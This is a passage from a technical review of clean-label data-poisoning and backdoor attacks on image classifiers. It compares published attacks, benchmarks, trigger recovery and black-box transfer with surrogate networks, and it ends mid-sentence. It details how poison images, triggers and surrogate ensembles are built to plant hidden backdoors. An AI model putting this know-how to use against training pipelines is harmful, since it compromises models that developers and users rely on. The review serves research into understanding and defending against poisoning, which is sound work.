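These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images and a limit of 16/255. Each addition helps on its own, and using both helps more. Accuracy on clean images was 92.2% with the poison images and 92.3% without. The choice of patch didn't matter much, since 24 runs with different random patches averaged 82%.

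Success depends heavily on the number of poison images and the pixel limit. It fell to 50% with 100 poison images and 25% with 50. With 500 images and a limit of 8/255, it was 37%. Yang and colleagues needed 20 images to reach 96%, but each of those images contains their checkerboard. The triggers are too different for an exact comparison, but hiding the trigger seems to weaken the attack far more when the victim trains from scratch than it did against Saha and colleagues' frozen extractor.

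On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues again altered 0.05% of the training set, with a limit of 16/255. The patch worked on 44% of source-class pictures with a ResNet-18, compared with 22% without retraining, and on 41% with a MobileNetV2. The poisoned networks were two to three percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than the clean networks. The clean networks seem to have been public downloads with a different training schedule, so the poison images may not have caused the difference.

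Retraining adds to the computation and data that gradient matching requires. For ImageNet, the attacker has to train a full network twice, for 80 passes each time, on a training set like the victim's. Geiping and colleagues' attacker needs only a downloaded network and the images to be altered.

However, this attacker does not need to control images of the intended class. When Souri and colleagues chose poison images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the attack succeeded 42% of the time with 500 images and 67% with 1,500. Collision attacks cannot do this, because they rely on the intended class's label to shift the decision boundary.

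Results varied widely between pairs of classes. Most CIFAR-10 trials with the full method exceeded 95%, so the 85% average includes a few in which the attack largely failed. Souri and colleagues suggest that objects in some source classes are so large that they dominate the picture even with the patch on it. They also warn practitioners not to assume that results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet will carry over to their own data.

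### Does the trigger stay secret?

Saha and colleagues argue that their attack is more practical than earlier backdoors partly because the trigger stays secret until the attacker uses it. The trigger is absent from the training data, so nobody can find it by looking through the images, but the trained model contains information about it.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, tried to take over backdoored models without the original trigger or any training data. They used an evasion attack on test pictures. The changes that fool an ordinary network look like meaningless noise, so the researchers first made the model more stable by adding random noise to many copies of each picture, removing it with a denoising network and taking the class that the model output most often. The changes needed to fool this version were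 large and often contained patches of saturated colour similar to the trigger's. A person then cropped one of these patches, or made a plain square of its colour, and pasted it on other pictures as a new trigger.

Their tests included models with Saha and colleagues' backdoor:

| Patch | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's original trigger | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Trigger that Sun and colleagues made | 99.8% | 82.3% |
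| Random crops from the altered pictures | 14.9% | 14.3% |

The substitute triggers worked at least as well as the original. Their lead over it may not mean much, because the two-class test used only 50 pictures and Sun and colleagues seem to report the best of several patches. But the gap between the substitutes and random crops is far too large for the small sample and selective reporting to explain.

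When Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean models, the models still classified most of the patched pictures correctly, so such patches do not fool every network. In a separate study with other backdoored models, volunteers new to backdoors made patches that worked on 97% of pictures with poisoned models and 6% with clean ones. Triggers without strong colours were harder to spot. One model had a BadNets backdoor rather than a hidden one, with a black-and-white trigger on pictures of pandas. The researchers had to use much larger changes to find a patch for it, but the patch succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the original trigger.

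The method requires a copy of the trained model and someone to judge which regions look suspicious, and Sun and colleagues designed it for patch triggers. Their hidden-trigger models also had frozen extractors, so the results may not apply to networks that learned the trigger from scratch, as in *Sleeper Agent*. Even so, the results suggest that people other than the attacker can use the backdoor. A developer could find a working trigger before releasing the model, and a stranger could find one after downloading it.

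In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a known trigger closes the backdoor. They planted four kinds of backdoor using mislabelled images, measured the average shift in features that each trigger caused, then searched for other changes to a picture that would produce the same shift and the attacker's intended class. Two repair methods cut the original trigger's success on CIFAR-10 to 7–21%, but the alternative changes still worked on 63–87% of pictures.

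Abad and colleagues' results are weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' experiments. They allowed changes of up to 32/255 and computed a new one for every picture, as an ordinary evasion attack does. On the same dataset, before any repair, an evasion attack that didn't use the backdoor's feature shift reached the intended class 94–100% of the time. Their main experiments don't include the same attack on clean models, so it's hard to tell how much of the success after repair comes from a surviving backdoor. Finding the feature shift also requires the original trigger, so the method helps a developer who already has the trigger but not a stranger looking for it.

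## Independent comparisons under common conditions

The papers that introduced these attacks used different networks, datasets, budgets and pixel limits, so their success rates don't show which attack is strongest. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues compared their convex polytope attack with feature collision but applied a fixed pixel limit only to the convex polytope attack. The original experiments were also small, with 30 trials each for feature collision, 50 for the convex polytope attack and ten for the hidden-trigger attack on CIFAR-10.

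Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the attacks in a single framework. For each trial, they randomly drew a target image, an intended class, the base images and one of ten trained copies of a network, then retrained the victim's model. Most of their results are averages over 100 trials. They scored backdoor attacks the same way, with one triggered target image per trial, so each success rate estimates the chance that a single attempt works.

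The comparison is not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein, one of its five authors, also co-wrote the papers that introduced feature collision, the convex polytope attack and *Witches' Brew*. But most of the results are unfavourable to those attacks, so his involvement is little reason to distrust the comparison.

### Reproducing the original results

They first recreated one setup from each of four papers as closely as they could:

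| Attack | Victim's training | Poison images | Pixel limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Small AlexNet, end-to-end fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 50 | None, with a 30% blend | 92% |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18, new last layer trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images | 5 | 25.5/255 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor (Turner and colleagues) | Narrow ResNet, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 500 | 16/255 | 86% |
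| Hidden trigger | Modified AlexNet, new last layer trained on CIFAR-10 | 800 | 16/255 | 69% |

Most of these setups favour the attacker. In every test except that of the clean-label backdoor, the attacker had a copy of the victim's pre-trained network, which had already been trained on the same CIFAR-10 images that the victim then used to retrain it.

Feature collision did better here than in the original paper, where about 60% of attacks with 50 poison images succeeded. When the attacker wanted airplanes classified as frogs, 80% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 53% that Shafahi and colleagues reported. The drops in the later tests are therefore unlikely to come from a poor reimplementation of the attack.

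### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then altered each setup in one respect and repeated the trials.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-original setup | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4% | 88% (already a ResNet-18) | 80% | 18% |
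| Pixel limit of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Extractor pre-trained on separate data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

"Ordinary training" here means rescaling the pixel values, using randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, and adjusting the weights with stochastic gradient descent. The clean-label backdoor almost stopped working because its trigger was a single patch in the lower right corner. The 1% figure therefore doesn't apply to Turner and colleagues' version, which has marks in all four corners.

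For the other three attacks, the change affected the pre-trained extractor. Augmentation raised the small AlexNet's accuracy on clean test images from 74% to 86% and the ResNet-18's from 87% to 95%. A more accurate extractor probably places more target images deep among others of their own class, where collision and polytope attacks fail most often.

The paper also blames stochastic gradient descent, but the evidence for that is mixed. With augmentation and Adam, the algorithm in the original experiments, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Switching to stochastic gradient descent cut convex polytope to 12% but left feature collision at 51%, slightly higher than before. (The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%; the figures here come from its appendix.)

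Feature collision's success rate fell to 4% when the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-18. If the whole network is fine-tuned, the attack relies on the network failing to separate the target image from the poison images, and a ResNet-18 can learn finer distinctions than a small AlexNet. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate also fell, although its feature extractor stayed frozen. This may be because a ResNet-18 averages each feature over the whole image just before the last layer, which would dilute the effect of a small patch.

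The 8/255 limit weakens feature collision because it leaves almost no room for the 30% blend. It also weakens the clean-label backdoor, because the attacker can't make the picture's content as hard to recognise and has to make the patch in the training images faint. Convex polytope lost only eight points, since small pixel changes can move an image a long way in the feature space of a frozen extractor the attacker knows. The hidden-trigger result is hard to interpret because the appendix gives that attack's original limit as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.

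Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a more typical form of transfer learning, in which the victim takes a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and retrains it on CIFAR-10. The convex polytope attack then succeeded in every trial. A feature extractor that has never learned the CIFAR-10 classes probably groups them less tightly, which leaves fewer clean neighbours to keep the target image in its own class. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell to 2%, as expected when the victim trains only the last layer and the network can't learn to detect a new patch.

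The paper concludes that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable, but for feature collision and the hidden-trigger attack, which were first tested on AlexNets, this test changed the network as well as the data. Compared with their results on a ResNet-18, both attacks did somewhat better with separate data, with feature collision rising from 4% to 16% and the hidden-trigger attack from 18% to 25%.

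The attacks' success also depends on the trigger's size and pattern. As the patch shrank from 8 × 8 pixels to 5 × 5 and then 3 × 3, the hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell from 69% to 33% and then 20%. A smaller patch shifts a picture's features less, which makes it harder for the classifier to separate patched pictures from clean ones of the same class. The clean-label backdoor worked 86% of the time with a 3 × 3 patch and 100% of the time with an 8 × 8 patch. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced its black-and-white pattern with a shrunken copy of the hidden-trigger attack's coloured patch, it succeeded only 2% of the time.

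Their evidence on class pairs is weaker than they suggest. They write that success rates "change dramatically" between specific and random pairs, but the convex polytope attack scored 83% on its original pair and 88% on random ones, a gap of about one standard error. Feature collision's rates differed more clearly, at 80% and 92%. Both attacks did worse on their original pair, so their inventors had not chosen an unusually easy one. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence from a much larger test of gradient matching. For photographs of ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the intended class, while for cats it ranged only from 92% to 99%.

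### Visible changes in "clean" images

All four papers describe their poison images as correctly labelled, but the original settings often visibly damaged the images. Besides the unrecognisable cat from feature collision, Schwarzschild and colleagues show an airplane image that the convex polytope attack covered in heavy noise.

The 8/255 limit comes from research on evasion attacks, where it is common. Using it makes comparisons fairer, but an attacker may care more about getting past automated filters than about fooling a person. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for backdoor attacks and defences, instead used several automatic measures of image quality. Most attacks barely changed the scores, but these measures don't test whether a labeller would notice anything odd.

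### Why a percentage is a poor measure of budget

To test whether a percentage is enough to describe a poisoning budget, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000:

| Poison images / all training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
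| 25 / 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex polytope is by far the strongest attack at the smallest size, but it is the weakest at the largest. The clean-label backdoor shows the opposite trend. Each rate comes from only 50 or 100 trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but these two trends are too large to be due to chance.

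A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so its last layer can easily fit 500 examples. With 50,000, it may misclassify some poison images, which would weaken the convex polytope attack. The number of clean images near the target also grows a hundredfold. So does the number of poison images, but the convex polytope algorithm stops once the target touches the polytope, so many of the extra images may contribute almost nothing. Feature collision moves every poison image toward the target, which may be why it benefits from having more of them.

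In the clean-label backdoor test, the victim's network has to learn the trigger from random starting weights. Five or 25 poison images seem too few, regardless of their share of the data. The success rate starts to climb between 200 and 300 poison images, close to the 300 that Turner and colleagues needed for their faint triggers.

The attacks in this experiment ran in their original setups, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same frozen CIFAR-100 feature extractor for all four attacks. Convex polytope's success rate peaked at 33% with 25 poison images in 2,500 and fell to 4% with 500 in 50,000. Feature collision showed no clear trend, and neither backdoor exceeded 10%. Convex polytope's success therefore declines in both settings, while the clean-label backdoor's rise depends on training from scratch.

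The number of poison images can also reverse a ranking when the dataset stays the same size. With 25 poison images among 2,500, convex polytope scored 33% and feature collision 22%. With 250, feature collision scored 93% and convex polytope 49%, but 250 images is the entire intended class in that dataset.

### The standard benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues used these lessons to design a benchmark with fixed conditions. Every attack uses the same randomly chosen targets and base images and may change each pixel by at most 8/255. Backdoor attacks may use any 5 × 5 patch. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim freezes a feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, 500 of the 50,000 training images may be poisoned.

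The second dataset, TinyImageNet, has 200 classes of 64 × 64-pixel images. The victim's extractor is trained on half the classes, and the attacker may poison 250 images from the other half. The from-scratch test also allows 250 poisoned images but has only 25 trials. In the white-box tests, the attacker has the victim's extractor, while the black-box results are averaged over two architectures that the attacker did not use.

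| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
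| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

These figures come from the main results table in the paper. Its appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 transfer rates for four attacks, such as 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope and 2% instead of 10% for hidden triggers in the white-box test. The online leaderboard of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues matches the main table on CIFAR-10, but lists feature collision at 32% instead of 2% in the TinyImageNet black-box test. The figures for Bullseye Polytope and *Witches' Brew* are the same in all three sources.

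Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest attack on a known frozen feature extractor, and *Witches' Brew* is the only one with much success against CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch. Many of the other success rates are too low to rank the attacks. A clean ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 transfer test is about 80% accurate, so if its errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 2% of random targets to the intended class without any poisoning.

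*Witches' Brew* succeeded 45% of the time on the ResNet-18 in the from-scratch test, half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had reported for the same architecture and number of poison images. They had allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, and the benchmark's tighter limit probably explains much of the gap. The benchmark's victim models also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 40.

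Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet is surprising for an attack designed around fixed features. The figure comes from only 25 trials and has a standard error of 10 points, but Xu and colleagues later found similar success rates of 34–75% across six groups of attacks on one TinyImageNet class, with just 50 poison images among 100,000. Networks reached only about 58% accuracy on this dataset in the benchmark, so many target images may lie close to a decision boundary even before poisoning.

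Xu and colleagues also reused the benchmark's CIFAR-10 transfer setup. The benchmark's averages for randomly chosen targets were 22% for feature collision and 85% for Bullseye Polytope. Both fall between the rates Xu and colleagues found for the images that were hardest and easiest to classify, which supports the benchmark's averages.

The low scores are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not redesign the attacks for the new conditions. For example, Turner and colleagues designed the clean-label backdoor for training from scratch, but the transfer test uses it against a frozen extractor. The attacker also makes poison images with a single surrogate, which particularly limits the attacks in the black-box tests. The benchmark covers only images of up to 64 × 64 pixels and a few convolutional networks, so its results could overstate or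 understate how well the attacks work on larger photographs or transformers.

### Later tests of backdoor triggers

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 10,000 backdoored models to find out which properties of a trigger matter most. They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch and the share of poisoned images, using four networks and three datasets. Trigger size generally mattered more than the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%.

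No patch position or colour worked best in every case. A black square in the corner of a handwritten digit image had little effect because the background there is already black. On TinyImageNet, patches worked well in the middle of the image but mostly failed in the corners.

These attacks used false labels, so the exact rates don't apply to clean-label backdoors. The effect of patch size does match what Schwarzschild and colleagues found for both of their backdoors. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, but their evidence is indirect. They found that an AlexNet with a frozen extractor hardly learned the trigger, and that it learned more when they let additional layers train. They never trained a full network from scratch for comparison.

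*BackdoorBench* includes 20 attacks, a few of them clean-label. When Wu and colleagues varied the trigger's strength in Turner and colleagues' attack, the success rate dropped sharply once the trigger was weaker than a fifth of full strength, which fits the attack's poor result under the 8/255 limit. They also found that networks usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones during training, but not when the trigger was a small BadNets patch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch is too small to withstand augmentation, the same weakness that reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate to 1%.

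One of their results seems to conflict with *Wicked Oddities*, in which poisoning unusual pictures greatly strengthened a clean-label attack. In their tests with 1% of the data poisoned, choosing the pictures that a clean model classified least confidently generally worked worse than choosing at random. But these attacks used false labels, which already force the network to rely on the trigger, so an attacker gains less from choosing pictures with confusing content.

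### How newer clean-label backdoors compare

The broadest recent comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who tested their checkerboard trigger against nine other clean-label backdoors. In their matched tests, every attack altered the same number of images, and nearly all had the same pixel limit. They also ran a separate CIFAR-10 test with 500 poison images, in which each of the older attacks used its own published settings. The table shows eight of the ten attacks:

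| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images, 10/255 | 100 ImageNet classes, 520 images, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Fixed sine-wave pattern | 0.4% | 0.1% | 93% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |
| *Sleeper Agent* (one source class) | 0.7% | 0% | 61% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10% | 1% | 93% |
| COMBAT | 6% | 58% | 92% |
| Editing objects' attributes with a generative model (no pixel limit) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
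| Checkerboard | 96% | 84% | 100% |

Yang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and they chose budgets at which their own attack works. But for attacks that need a surrogate model, they used one with the same architecture as the victim, which should have helped those attacks. The matched tests are good evidence that the checkerboard needs fewer poison images than the others on CIFAR-10. The older attacks can still be effective, since five of the seven in the table succeeded more than 60% of the time with 500 images.

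The ranking here also changes with the dataset. On photographs of celebrities' faces, again with 20 poison images, *Sleeper Agent* rose to 36% and Yu and colleagues' attack to 48%, while the checkerboard reached 100%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the smoother backgrounds in these photographs make their trigger stand out.

With 500 poison images on CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 86% of the time in Schwarzschild and colleagues' reproduction, 1% of the time after they added ordinary data augmentation, and 23% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test. A developer who saw only one of these results could conclude that the attack was either reliable or useless.

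## Tests on models and images the attacker has not seen

Most of the high success rates so far come from attackers who had the victim's network or at least knew its architecture. An attacker who knows less has to make the poison images on surrogate models. This is harder for poisoning than for evasion, partly because the victim's decision boundary doesn't exist until training ends. Zhu and colleagues add that an evasion attacker can often query the victim's model and train a close copy on the answers, while someone who posts poison images online has no model to query.

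A poisoning attacker also has less room for error than an evasion attacker, who can push the target image's feature further past the boundary than necessary to be safe. The poison image's feature has to be close to the target's. Consider again the toy extractor that computes x₁ + 20x₂, with the boundary at 0.5 and the intended class below it. An evasion attacker can change the target image from (1, 0) to (1, −0.05), which lowers its feature from 1 to 0. If the victim's extractor computes x₁ + 18x₂ instead, the feature is 0.1, still well past the boundary. But the poison image at (0.0025, 0.050) now has a feature of about 0.90 instead of 0.999, while the target image's feature stays at 1, so training can put the boundary between them.

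### What the attacker may not know

"Black-box" can mean several kinds of ignorance. The attacker may not know the victim's weights, architecture or training settings, the data behind its feature extractor, or the exact picture the model will see at test time. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a framework that makes such assumptions explicit. It describes an attacker along four dimensions:

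- **Features:** which parts of the input the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method.
- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which parts of the input the attacker can change.

Weights, architecture and training settings belong under Algorithm, and pre-training data belongs under Instances. An unknown test picture fits best under Features, but the match is looser because the framework assumes the attacker can read the target. Suciu and colleagues cropped the edges off the attacker's pictures to imitate an attacker who doesn't know a self-driving car's camera angle.

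They used the framework to compare an evasion attack on handwritten digits with StingRay, their own poisoning attack on CIFAR-10, which resembles feature collision. The table gives success rates on the victim's model over 100 attempts, including those that had failed on the surrogate:

| Limit on the attacker | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 74% |
| Cannot see the edges of the pictures | 3–7% | 67–74% |
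| Surrogate has fewer layers or neurons | 10–20% | 68–72% |
| Has only 70% of the training images | 18% | 76% |
| Trains the surrogate partly on other images | 18–19% | 68–74% |
| Can change only part of each picture | 4–80% | 72–79% |

Poisoning transferred far better than evasion here, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't show that poisoning transfers better in general. The two attacks used different datasets, and the StingRay test was easy for the attacker. The victim's network was already trained, and the poison images were added during a few further updates, where they made up at least an eighth of each batch. The intended class was always the one the surrogate ranked second for the target image.

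How much limited knowledge weakens an attack also depends on the target system. When Suciu and colleagues used StingRay against a malware detector, hiding 40% of the features from the attacker cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 13%.

### Many surrogates and dropout

Zhu and colleagues tried to make poison images that would work on a network the attacker had not seen by making them work on many networks the attacker had. They trained 18 surrogate networks, three for each of six architectures, and attacked eight victim networks whose feature extractors were frozen. Six victims had the same architectures as the surrogates but different random starting weights. The other two, a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures that the attacker had not used.

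With five poison images among the 500 used for fine-tuning, feature collision did not succeed more than 50% of the time against any victim model. The convex polytope attack's success rate was near or above 50% against most of them. However, all the surrogate and victim models were trained on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the victims were not entirely unfamiliar to the attacker.

Each surrogate takes up memory, which limits how many an attacker can use. Zhu and colleagues used dropout to get the effect of more surrogates from their 18. Dropout switches off each neuron at random with probability p and multiplies the outputs of the remaining neurons by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. With p at 0.25, a neuron whose normal output is 4 gives 5.33 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 4.

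Dropout turns off a new random set of neurons in each round of the attack, so the poison images have to work on a slightly different network each time. Even ten neurons can be on or off in 1,024 combinations. These networks share most of their weights, though, so they probably vary less than separately trained networks. Zhu and colleagues report that dropout improved transfer, but their published comparison covers only one target image.

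Dropout causes a problem for Bullseye Polytope because the exact point it targets shifts with every draw. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged the poison images' features over three draws in each round. Against end-to-end fine-tuning, this raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points but increased the computing time from 15 to 98 minutes.

To check whether frogs and ships were an unusually easy pair, they also tested the attack on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five target images each. It succeeded 41% of the time on the eight frozen-extractor victim models, compared with 47% for frogs classified as ships.

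### Different pre-training data

Both groups then tested their attacks without access to the victim's pre-training data. Zhu and colleagues trained their surrogates on CIFAR-10 images that were not in the training data of the victim's feature extractor. The convex polytope attack still worked on some victims, including some whose architectures were not among the surrogates. It transferred better to large networks than to small ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because large networks overfit more.

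When Aghakhani and colleagues ran a similar test with no overlap in training images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. In their main experiments, where the overlap was complete, Bullseye Polytope had reached 42.5% after 800 rounds. The lack of overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the victim's extractor also had half as many training images in the new test. Centring the target raised success by 6 to 9 points when half the images overlapped, but by almost nothing when none did.

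Even this attacker had pictures from the same collection as the victim's, in the same ten classes and at the same size. An attacker who gathered photographs independently would probably do worse.

### Unfamiliar architectures

When the victim retrains every layer, an unfamiliar architecture is a bigger obstacle. Zhu and colleagues' attack at several depths worked on victims that shared an architecture with a surrogate but was very difficult to transfer to GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates'. Aghakhani and colleagues improved on these results for every victim except GoogLeNet.

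The attack's success depends on more than whether the surrogates include the victim's architecture. When Zhu and colleagues used only the last layer's features, the attack never succeeded against a ResNet-50, even though the surrogates included ResNet-50s. Its highest success rate, which was still low, was against a ResNet-18, an architecture the surrogates did not include. The researchers suggest that a weaker network is easier to poison because it is worse at telling the target image from the poison images.

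Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested unfamiliar architectures, using poison images from their near-original setups. Success rates fell from 92% to 4% for feature collision, from 88% to 16% for convex polytope and from 69% to 2% for the hidden-trigger attack. The drop for feature collision is weak evidence about transfer, because the new victim was a ResNet-18, and the attack succeeded only 4% of the time on that network even when the attacker had a copy. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 18% of the time on a known ResNet-18, so not knowing the architecture did account for the fall from 18% to 2%.

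These attackers used a single surrogate. In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker several, in the transfer-learning setup of their benchmark:

| Attack | Poison images | Known victim, one surrogate | Known victim, several surrogates | Unfamiliar victims, one surrogate | Unfamiliar victims, several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 23% | 17% | 7% | 19.5% |
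| Feature collision | 100 | 59% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| Feature collision | 250 | 93% | 79% | 17% | 69% |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 24% | 22% | 8% | 22% |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 38% | 33% | 2.5% | 28% |
| Convex polytope | 250 | 49% | 47% | 5% | 37% |

With 250 poison images, using several surrogate models instead of one raised feature collision's success against victim models the attacker had not seen from 17% to 69%, so the benchmark's limit of one surrogate lowers the attack's black-box scores. But those 250 images make up the whole intended class. With 50 images, a fifth of the class, feature collision reached only 19.5%.

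The appendix doesn't list the surrogate models either. If they included the architectures of the "unfamiliar" victim models, the test was grey-box. That would explain why, with 50 poison images, both attacks did at least as well on these victims as on the known victim.

Geiping and colleagues reported results for *Witches' Brew* in the benchmark's from-scratch test. When they made the poison images with one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 victims with unknown weights, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, an older and very different architecture. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates raised success on ResNet-18 victims to 55% but did not help on VGG11, where it was 7%. Success on VGG11 rose to 35% only when they used six surrogates, including two VGG11s.

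The clearest test of unfamiliar architectures comes from Souri and colleagues, who separated surrogate groups that included the victim's architecture from groups that didn't. They used *Sleeper Agent* on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images and a pixel limit of 16/255:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with the victim's architecture, retrained during the attack | 85% | 73% | 75% |
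| One ResNet-18, retrained during the attack | not applicable | 29% | 32% |
| Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| Six networks, some with the victim's architecture | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Using a varied set of surrogates recovered much of what the attacker lost by not knowing the architecture, even without retraining. The choice of surrogate also mattered. The attack succeeded on 57% of triggered pictures when the surrogate was a single VGG11 and the victim was a ResNet-18, but on only 32% when the two were swapped. In all these tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the victim's dataset, so the 42–63% range applies to an attacker who has the data but doesn't know the architecture.

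Backdoors whose trigger appears in the training images depend less on a good surrogate, because the victim's network learns the trigger from the images themselves and the attacker doesn't have to predict the victim's features as precisely. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the clean-label backdoor in a setup close to the original, using different architectures for surrogate and victim, and found an 86% success rate. Narcissus also worked without knowledge of the victim's architecture.

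### A commercial training service

Geiping and colleagues also tested *Witches' Brew* on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. They used a ResNet-18 to make the poison images, altered 0.1% of ImageNet, and uploaded the dataset. The intended class was the resulting model's top guess in one of five training runs and among its top five guesses in all of them.

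Only the first-place result would count as a success in the other experiments, so the success rate is one in five for a single target image. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, four times the benchmark's limit. The test shows that poison images can affect a commercial system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but it is far too small to show how often such attacks would succeed.

### Private models built on public networks

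A company may keep its finished model secret but build it on a network that anyone can download. If the company freezes that network and uses it as a feature extractor, only the last layer is secret. Keeping that layer secret gives little protection, because a polytope attack works on any linear classifier that fits the poison images. Having the wrong extractor does hinder the attacker. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 transfer test, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success from 85% to 8.5%. A company that uses a public extractor is relying mainly on the attacker not knowing which one it chose.

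Retraining all the layers doesn't necessarily remove the danger. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), planted hidden-trigger backdoors in pre-trained networks that the victim then fine-tuned end to end. The trigger was a real tennis ball in a photograph of a cat, and the attacker altered 20% of the intended class:

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | DeiT-tiny victim |
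|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 81.5% | 86.5% | 91.5% | 21.5% |
| Best of the other three architectures | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| All four architectures together | 87.4% | 88.5% | 93.7% | 37.2% |

A single surrogate with the wrong architecture was almost useless. The drop was much sharper than in Souri and colleagues' experiments, where one wrong surrogate still gave about 30%. This may be because the surrogates and victims here probably started from the same public weights whenever their architectures matched, so the attack could exploit details of those weights as well as the architecture. Dao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

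In the bottom row, one set of poison images worked against all four candidate networks, at least as well as images made for each network alone. Keeping its choice of network secret therefore gives a company only weak protection if there are few likely candidates. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could cover dozens of networks, and each added network requires more computation.

DeiT-tiny, a small transformer, was the hardest to attack even when the attacker knew the architecture. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger, which needs no surrogate, was also weaker against transformers than against convolutional networks. These results are some evidence that older studies overstate the risk to newer designs, but they come from a few small networks. Dao and colleagues' transfer test leaves out large public extractors such as CLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINO, trained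 on unlabeled images. The geometry of a polytope attack applies to any frozen extractor, but tests would need to show whether small pixel changes can move images far enough in the feature spaces of these larger networks.

### Another picture of the same target

If the target of a triggerless attack is a physical object, such as the attacker's car, the camera will take a picture of it that the attacker has never seen.

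Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a very simple version of this problem by mirroring the target image after making the poison images. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's fell from 88% to 40%. They treat these figures as an upper limit on how often the attacks would succeed on new photographs, which differ from the original in more ways than a mirror image does.

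That limit may not hold for every network. The extractors in these two tests were trained without flipped copies, so their training did not push them to give an image and its mirror image similar features. A network trained with ordinary augmentation might give the two nearly the same features, in which case flipping the target image would hinder the attacks less. But both attacks were also weaker against such networks when the target image was unchanged.

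Aghakhani and colleagues tried to make an attack that works on many views of an object. They replaced the target's feature vector in the Bullseye Polytope objective with the average over N pictures of the target:

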